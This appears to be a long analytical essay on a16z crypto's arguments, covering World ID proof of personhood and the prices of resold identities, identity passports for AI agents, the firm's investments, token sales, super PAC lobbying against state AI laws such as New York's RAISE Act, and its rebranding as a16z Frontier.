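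The phone also hashes the secret together with an identifier for the website. The resulting number is the same on every visit, so the website can refuse a second account. Each website gets a different number, so websites can't work out that accounts on different sites belong to the same person.

Only the public list needs a blockchain. Storing the list there keeps World from showing different lists to different websites or removing someone unnoticed. The scan, the uniqueness check and the phone's calculation all happen elsewhere, so nobody can tell from the blockchain whether an entry belongs to a real person.

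### The price of 10,000 identities

According to a16z crypto, getting a second World ID by scanning again is "almost impossible." But an attacker could buy IDs from other people if they are willing to sell. If each ID costs *p* dollars, *n* accounts on one website cost about *n* × *p* dollars.

*Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the crypto investigator ZachXBT accused World of having created a black market in verified accounts. CoinGape describes a screenshot ZachXBT shared in which sellers offered accounts for as little as $0.50. In 2023, Gizmodo reported an offer of about $30. For comparison, University of Cambridge researchers found that passing an American phone-number check for a fake account cost an average of 26 cents in the year to July 2025.

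| Barrier | Price per account | 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| US phone number | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| World ID, 2026 offer | $0.50 | $5,000 |
| World ID, 2023 offer | $30 | $300,000 |

At the 2026 price, getting past an iris scan costs only about twice as much as getting past a text-message check. Because proofs on different websites can't be linked, a buyer could also use the same 10,000 IDs to open accounts on 20 services, at 2.5 cents per account.

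These prices are weak evidence. A screenshot of an offer doesn't show that the accounts work, and Biometric Update made the same point about the iris scans on sale in 2023. World replied then that it had found a few hundred cases of people passing on verified IDs. Prices would also rise with demand, since every ID needs a real person. An attacker who wanted a million IDs would have to buy from one in every 18 holders. Scarcity therefore protects better against someone who needs millions of accounts than against someone who needs a few thousand, which may be enough to swing an online poll or fill a product page with reviews.

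World counters resale with Face Auth, which compares a live selfie with a signed copy of the Orb's face image stored on the user's phone. A buyer's face won't match. The seller could still take the selfie for a fee, but the buyer would then have to pay at every check rather than once. If sellers charged 50 cents for a monthly selfie, 10,000 accounts would cost $60,000 a year. Face Auth also requires the phone to distinguish a live face from a deepfake of the right person, and a16z crypto says defenders lose that kind of contest.

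Holders can also lend their identity with World's approval. Biometric Update reports that in March 2026 World introduced AgentKit, which lets AI agents act on behalf of verified humans. This is a sensible way to let a website limit each person to, say, three bookings, however many agents they use. But the proof then shows only that a person is behind the account, so users of a dating app or forum can no longer use it to determine whether a human wrote a message.

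### Who uses it, and what have regulators decided?

World had verified about 17.9 million people by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That is about 0.2 percent of the world's population. a16z crypto had reported "more than 17 million" six months earlier, so the total had grown by at most 0.9 million. Larger figures also count people who have only installed the app. According to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*, 13.75 million of what were then 26 million "World IDs" belonged to people who had never visited an Orb. World's original goal was a billion people by 2023.

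World's partners include the dating app Tinder, the software companies Okta and Vercel, and Zoom, where a badge now marks verified participants in video calls. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, says the check matches the Orb image, a selfie and the video feed, and stays valid for 24 hours by default. He also notes that Pantera Capital and the crypto arm of Bain Capital, two of the first firms due to try it, had bought World's token, so their interest is poor evidence of independent demand. World launched a version for banks at the same time, but Abrams (2026), in *World launches World ID suite for banks*, found no bank named as a user.

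Data-protection authorities and a court have objected to World's collection of biometric data and to the tokens it gives people who enroll. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning in May 2024 because collecting face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive." In January 2025, Brazil's data-protection authority barred payment for scans. Kenya's High Court ordered World in May 2025 to delete the biometric data it had collected there, finding that World had obtained consent through inducement. The Philippine privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025, calling the tokens "undue influence."

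World's defense rests mainly on privacy. The company told Fortune (2025) that it stores no biometric data and that the verification information stays on the user's phone. Its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune in October 2026 that "everything is open source and auditable" (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*). The claim about biometric data depends on whether fragments of an iris code count as personal data. Bavaria's regulator, which supervises World in the European Union, ordered it in December 2024 to offer proper deletion, and World appealed, arguing that its data is anonymous. Deletion is hard to reconcile with the system's design because the system has to remember something about everyone who has enrolled, or people could delete their records and enroll again.

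Neither reply addresses the rulings on consent. Open code can't show that a poor person who accepted tokens for a scan chose freely. An ID is also worthless until many services accept it, so World uses the tokens to attract people before then, much as Helium used tokens to pay for hotspots before it had customers. Where courts forbid the payments, the ID itself has to be useful enough to attract people, and a16z crypto conceded in June 2025 that it had not yet seen many uses "with meaningful scale."

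### One issuer or many?

a16z crypto's essay warns that "whoever controls identity effectively controls participation." World is open to the same charge, since Tools for Humanity is the sole distributor of Orbs, according to Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. The company says it eventually wants other organizations to make Orbs and issue World IDs.

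In a 2023 essay, *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin explained that outsiders can inspect the Orb's published designs but can't easily verify that a particular Orb follows them. A manufacturer that built in a back door could create any number of fake people, and the blockchain would list them all as real.

In June 2025, in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, Buterin objected to any rule of one identity per person, whoever issues it. Many people keep one account under their real name and others for views they don't want their employer to see. They would lose that protection if every service allowed only one account per person. Zero-knowledge proofs also don't protect people from coercion. In a design like World's original one, a government that forces someone to hand over their secret can recompute their number for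 every website and link all their accounts.

Buterin would ideally like *n* identities to cost about *n*² rather than *n*. If the first cost a dollar, five would cost $25, which an ordinary person could afford, but 10,000 would cost $100 million. No single issuer can enforce such a price when holders are free to sell their identities. He thinks many competing issuers would come closest to this ideal, because an attacker who had used up the issuers that were easy to get identities from would have to turn to harder ones.

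*Personhood credentials*, a 2024 paper by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, also allows for several issuers. It requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to trace a person's activity across services, even if the issuer and the services collude. The issuer could be a government or another trusted body, and the system doesn't need biometrics or a blockchain. Credentials would expire, so a stolen or sold one would lose its value. Eddy Lazzarin, a16z crypto's chief technology officer, is a co-author.

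Governments have a head start in issuing credentials because they already keep registers of citizens. EU law requires member states to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and Google has built zero-knowledge proofs into its wallet to let people prove their age without showing their name. But a government can refuse a credential to a dissident or issue thousands to its own propagandists, and many people have no usable identity documents. The best argument for including World as one of several issuers is that it can enroll a refugee who has no passport.

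### Passports for AI agents

a16z crypto would also give AI agents identities. Sam Broner, an investment partner at the fund, describes a portable "passport" showing how to pay an agent, what it can do, whom it works for and how it has behaved. A version of this exists. BlockEden.xyz (2026) describes ERC-8004, a standard launched on Ethereum in January 2026. It gives each agent a unique token as its identity, and separate registries collect signed feedback and independent checks of its work.

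The feedback registry has the same problem as the human internet. Creating an agent costs almost nothing, so its owner can create 1,000 more to praise it. A reputation is informative only if reviewers are scarce or have paid for the service they review. Agents' passports therefore need to be backed by a proof of personhood or some other cost.

They also need merchants to accept them. a16z crypto's *The missing infrastructure for AI agents*, from April 2026, predicts that merchants will keep blocking agents until a common identity standard emerges. In *Welcome to the B2A Economy*, Andreessen Horowitz consumer investors Moore and Moore (2026) expect the blocking to end because companies will compete for the business of agents, which they say already make up most web traffic. Agents may then use an identity from an AI company. 江 (2026), in *B2A崛起！Agent 14大应用与Infra赛道一文看懂*, a Chinese summary of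 the same essay, cites "Sign in with ChatGPT," which lets people log in to other companies' products with their ChatGPT identity. This is convenient, but it makes the AI company the kind of gatekeeper Dixon wants to avoid.

By November 2026 the fund was arguing that companies need proof of what an agent is allowed to do more urgently than they need a way for it to pay in crypto. This fits the small sums that agents have spent through x402. Basis Desk's *a16z* (2026), an AI-written news summary, outlines the fund's article *Enterprises need more than payments to put agents to work*. The article cites a January survey of 150 corporate IT and security managers, in which 69 percent saw security risks as an obstacle to adopting agents and only 27 percent thought their existing identity systems could govern agents at scale.

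To delegate authority, a manufacturer could sign a statement that its agent may order up to $5,000 of parts from a certain supplier until Friday. The supplier would check the signature, the limit and the date, then look up whether the manufacturer had withdrawn the permission. The limits have to be narrow because one signature can authorize a series of actions that the user never reviewed, as a16z crypto's *Agency by design* warns.

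The fund proposes using a blockchain as the shared register of these permissions and withdrawals. The signatures work without a blockchain, and the manufacturer could publish withdrawals on its own server, since it decides when to withdraw the authority. A shared register becomes more useful when an agent passes work to other companies' agents and no participant wants a competitor to run the register. Even then, the startups selling it would have to displace the identity software that large companies already use.

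## What does the firm stand to gain, and what do critics say about its lobbying?

a16z crypto has invested in several of the projects it recommends as answers to AI centralization. The firm raised $350 million in 2018, $4.5 billion for its fourth fund in 2022 and $2.2 billion for its fifth in May 2026 (Weiss, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm raises $2.2 billion for fifth venture fund*). The five funds total $9.8 billion.

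A venture firm invests other people's money, typically charging about 2 percent a year and keeping 20 percent of the profit. On those terms, if the $2.2 billion fund tripled in value, the firm would keep $880 million of the $4.4 billion profit.

A fund that holds tokens gains more from publicity than one that holds only shares in startups. Few readers can buy shares in a private company, but anyone who likes an essay about World can buy its token the same day. That demand supports the price of the tokens a16z holds. White thinks the firm has a strong incentive to promote crypto regardless of how the industry is doing.

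### Holdings on both sides

Andreessen Horowitz has invested in projects that match three of Dixon's four promises: Helium for shared ownership, Story Protocol for paying creators, and World for proving who is human. In May 2025, the firm and Bain Capital's crypto arm bought $135 million of World's token. Andreessen Horowitz also invested in 2013 in Coinbase, which later introduced the x402 payment standard.

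The firm also has stakes in companies whose power it argues blockchains can counter. Duong (2026), a researcher at Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, lists OpenAI among the firm's holdings. Andreessen Horowitz led a large funding round for the French developer Mistral in 2023 and joined one for Elon Musk's xAI in 2024. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, joined Facebook's board in 2008.

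Sam Altman runs OpenAI and also chairs World's parent company. Andreessen Horowitz can profit both from software that makes fake people easy to create and from a token whose value depends on telling them apart from real ones. This matters even if nobody planned it. The firm makes money whether AI stays concentrated in OpenAI or blockchains disperse it, so its investments are poor evidence of which outcome it expects.

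White and Roberts both complain that Dixon's book doesn't disclose his firm's financial interests. In her Citation Needed review, White says it is full of glowing references to companies a16z has backed, "completely devoid of any disclosures." She adds that Dixon condemns Big Tech's gatekeepers without mentioning his firm's part in their rise. Roberts was startled that Dixon presents Helium as a success without naming Andreessen Horowitz as its main investor. He also notes that the book omits failures Dixon backed, such as Dfinity, a "world computer" project that raised nearly $170 million.

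Dixon has never hidden that he runs a crypto fund, but readers also need to know which of his examples he has a stake in. Otherwise they can't judge whether he chose Helium because it was the best example or because he had a stake in it. The omission makes his selection of evidence less trustworthy, particularly since he also leaves out the failures, but it doesn't make his argument about networks wrong.

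### Has the fund sold its tokens?

Roberts reports a more serious accusation from critics, that venture firms including Andreessen Horowitz buy tokens cheaply before the public can, then sell them to the public at a high price. He doesn't decide whether the critics are right. If they are, some of the "ownership" that Dixon promises users would consist of tokens that insiders sold to them at a profit.

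Dixon replies that the fund hardly sells. In December 2022, he said it had kept 95 percent of everything it had invested in, according to The Block's *a16z crypto funds still have billions to deploy, says co-founder Chris Dixon* (2022). Investors commit their money for at least ten years, and most of a venture fund's returns come late, so he considers selling good assets early the worst mistake it can make. In January 2024, he told Albergotti (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz’s crypto boss isn’t backing down*, that the fund had kept 94 percent of its tokens. Albergotti had heard that the first fund made scheduled sales that returned a lot of money, and suggested that the other 6 percent could be very lucrative. Dixon said he was limited in what he could say about it, but that the fund had held for multiple years "in all cases."

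Albergotti's question is a good one. Suppose a fund buys 20 tokens for $1 million each, and one of them rises a hundredfold. If the fund sells that one and keeps the other 19, it has kept 95 percent of what it bought, measured by cost. It has also collected $100 million, five times what it spent on all 20, and the public might have bought at the peak. Dixon hasn't said whether his percentages count positions, cost or current value. The age of the holdings matters too. In 2022, much of the portfolio was only a year or two old, and early investors often have to wait longer than that to sell.

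Still, the figure is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that a fund sells everything as soon as it can. A fund that holds through a crash loses money along with other investors. The Wall Street Journal reported that a16z's flagship crypto fund lost 40 percent of its value in the first half of 2022.

Dixon made a different claim on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, saying that no company the firm was involved with sold tokens to the public and that the firm wouldn't allow it. The crypto news site Protos disputed this in an article copied in CryptoPanic's *Chris Dixon says a16z doesn’t sell its crypto tokens*. It pointed out that Dfinity had distributed tokens to people who "donated" to its foundation, and that the firm had also backed Fei, a stablecoin project that failed at its launch. Fei had offered its tokens to anyone with ether, Ethereum's currency. These cases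 seem to contradict Dixon's claim about the companies, but they don't show whether the fund itself sold tokens.

Dixon says he wants the law to settle the matter. He told Albergotti that one of the main things his firm pushed for in Washington was long lockups, periods in which insiders and venture firms may not sell.

### What the firm wanted from Congress

The firm works in crypto politics mainly through Fairshake, a super PAC. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. A second super PAC, Leading the Future, does similar work for the AI industry.

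| Donor | Recipient | Elections | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Fairshake | 2024 | $44 million by July 2024 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Fairshake | 2026 | $24 million to $47 million |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | 2026 | $50 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | 2026 | $25 million by June 2026 |

The first figure comes from election records cited by Fortune (2024). Schwartz (2024) reported that Dixon had announced a $25 million gift in May of that year. The figure for 2026 is a range because two sums may overlap. The firm pledged more than $23 million in November 2024, according to Bloomberg (2024), and Axios' *Leading crypto PAC has already raised $193M for 2026* (2026) reported a new contribution of $24 million, which may or may not include that pledge.

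Duong's figures also show that four donors gave Fairshake nearly all of its recent money. Ripple, Coinbase and Uniswap, all backed by Andreessen Horowitz, gave it more than $81 million between January 2025 and mid-2026. The firm itself gave $24 million, which brings the total to about $105 million of the $106.2 million Fairshake raised in roughly the same period.

The industry got the first of its two major laws in July 2025, when President Trump signed the GENIUS Act. It requires companies that issue stablecoins to back them with cash or similarly safe assets, and gives banks and payment companies clear rules for using them. *The Precautionary Empire*, an essay McCune (2025) wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, calls the law a "major milestone." In comments later that year, the firm asked the Treasury to leave decentralized stablecoins, which no company issues, outside the new requirements.

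The second bill, the CLARITY Act, covers nearly all other tokens. Dixon complains that the existing rules reward pointless coins. He told Albergotti that he could legally create a "Chris coin" with no purpose, but would get into trouble if he built a game around it, because securities law focuses on the team whose work might raise the price. According to Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, the bill would divide supervision between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates commodity derivatives. A token would start under the SEC and move to the CFTC once its blockchain qualified as "mature," which broadly means that no person or group controls it. Some decentralized finance would be exempt from certain requirements.

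This fits Dixon's ideas well, since it rewards networks for giving up control. It would also benefit his fund directly, because exchanges could list tokens with less legal risk, making the tokens easier to sell and probably more valuable.

The House passed the bill in 2025, but it stalled in the Senate. A motion to take it up needed 60 votes and failed 49–50 on 15 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?* (Daodu, 2026) explains that the bill will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027. Patrick Witt, a former White House crypto adviser, put the odds of reviving parts of it as separate bills below 50 percent in Basis Desk's *Patrick Witt* (2026).

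The November elections weakened the industry's position. A Fairshake spokesman pointed out that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reported that Fairshake won all 74 contests in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its $154.5 million went to losing causes. The largest loss was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown, a longtime critic of the industry, returned to the Senate although crypto groups had spent $64 million to stop him. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, reported that Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat despite nearly $2 million of crypto support.

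### Opposing state AI laws

Andreessen Horowitz wants one light set of national AI rules in place of state laws. Andreessen wrote in November 2025 that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer." The next month, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI rules. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, cites a Bloomberg report that a16z had helped influence the order's contents.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with the same goal. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among its largest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Its main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him in a Democratic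 primary for Congress in June 2026. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Darline Graham lost a Senate election in South Carolina despite $4.8 million of support from the group, its biggest bet on a competitive race.

Critics see a contradiction between this spending and Dixon's warnings. His fund warns that a few companies are gaining control of AI, while the heads of his firm and the president of one of those companies finance a campaign against AI rules. Duong calls Fairshake and Leading the Future "intertwined" because they share donors and have spent on some of the same races. White also objects that Dixon's book attacks concentrated power without mentioning his firm's role in building it.

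The $50 million came from Andreessen and Horowitz personally, not from Dixon's fund, though all three men are partners in the same firm. Dixon is also milder than the campaign and accepts some role for regulation.

### Whom did the RAISE Act cover?

The firm answers that regulation causes concentration. Its founders argue in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) that dominant companies "wire the government against startup competitors" by seeking rules that only they can afford to follow. They call startups "Little Tech" and say they support politicians who help them and oppose those who don't, regardless of party. McCune compares regulation to a moat around a castle. He says that more than 1,000 community banks have closed since Congress tightened financial rules in 2010, while the largest banks grew. But the number of American commercial banks had already fallen from about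 14,000 in the mid-1980s to about 6,500 by 2010, which weakens the comparison.

The general argument is plausible. A compliance team that costs $1 million a year could ruin a five-person company but would barely affect Google. But the argument holds only if the rules apply to small companies, and McCune names the RAISE Act as one that risks creating barriers of this kind for them.

The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train "frontier" models. A frontier model was one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, with an exception for models distilled from others. These developers had to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

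Llama 3.1, Meta's largest open model of 2024, took less than half the threshold amount of computation to train, and Covenant-72B took about a two-hundredth of it. The bill also exempted universities doing academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December 2025, and the final law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

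The RAISE Act put its costs on companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta and spared nearly all startups. If anything, a rule like that slightly helps small competitors. The argument that regulation gives large companies a moat therefore fails for this bill, whose co-author is the candidate Leading the Future spent the most to defeat.

The argument is stronger against other bills. McCune also objects to California's AB 1018, which covers automated decisions about things like jobs and housing and could affect far smaller companies. A rule for large companies can also hurt startups indirectly. If the risk of penalties led Meta to stop releasing open models, small companies that build on them would lose their starting point, and there would be less of the open-source AI that Dixon favors. That risk calls for careful provisions for open models, but it hardly justifies opposing every state's rules.

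Spending by the two leading AI startups, or the people who run them, also only partly fits the firm's claim that incumbents want regulation to keep out competitors. OpenAI's president funded the same side as the firm, against regulation. Anthropic fits the claim better, as it is a major backer of Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and spent about $15 million supporting Bores.

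### From a16z crypto to a16z Frontier

When Albergotti asked in January 2024 why Dixon was still promoting crypto while his colleagues moved to language models, he answered, "I could go do AI. I just really believe in this." Rival investors were expanding into AI when a16z crypto raised its fifth fund in May 2026, and Weiss asked whether it would follow. A spokesperson replied that the fund was "100% dedicated to investing in crypto entrepreneurs." In its announcement, which Kostov (2026) reposted in *a16z raised a $2.2B crypto fund*, a16z crypto gave AI as a reason to stay with crypto. It argued that open networks would become more valuable because AI systems were opaque and the internet's infrastructure was "more consolidated than ever."

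On 22 October, Dixon announced that the same $2.2 billion fund would also invest in other new technologies, and that a16z crypto would become a16z Frontier. In *a16z Frontier* (2026), he calls this an expansion and promises to keep investing in crypto and lobbying for it. He expects AI to create networks in which people and software agents trade with one another, and thinks blockchains will play "a significant role" by moving the money and attracting the first users. He doesn't mention AI centralization, the danger that had justified the fund in May.

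Dixon attributes the change to success. Banks and payment companies now launch products on blockchains without calling themselves crypto companies, so the label "matters less now." Similarly, nobody calls a shop with a website an internet company anymore.

The name change can also be read as a retreat. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Venture giant Andreessen Horowitz drops ‘crypto’ from name of blockchain fund*, calls it a reversal of the May statement and notes that Paradigm and Haun Ventures, two other prominent crypto investors, had also broadened their scope. Tomlin (2026), in *A16z’s crypto predictions aged like milk*, recalls that Ali Yahya, then a partner at the fund, mocked "fair weather" investors in 2023 for chasing AI. Tomlin also compares Dixon's hope for a billion daily crypto users with the fund's 2025 estimate of 40 to 70 million monthly users.

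Both readings have some merit because they concern different parts of the thesis. Stablecoins are becoming ordinary infrastructure. But Weiss observes that many of the fund's best investments were in exchanges and financial infrastructure, not in the user-owned internet the book describes. Dixon himself writes in his announcement that people can build "both centralized and decentralized financial services" on blockchains. If so, a bank or an AI company can use a blockchain and remain a gatekeeper.

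The wider remit means Dixon's fund can now also buy shares in ordinary AI companies, so it can profit from AI whether or not blockchains spread ownership of the technology.
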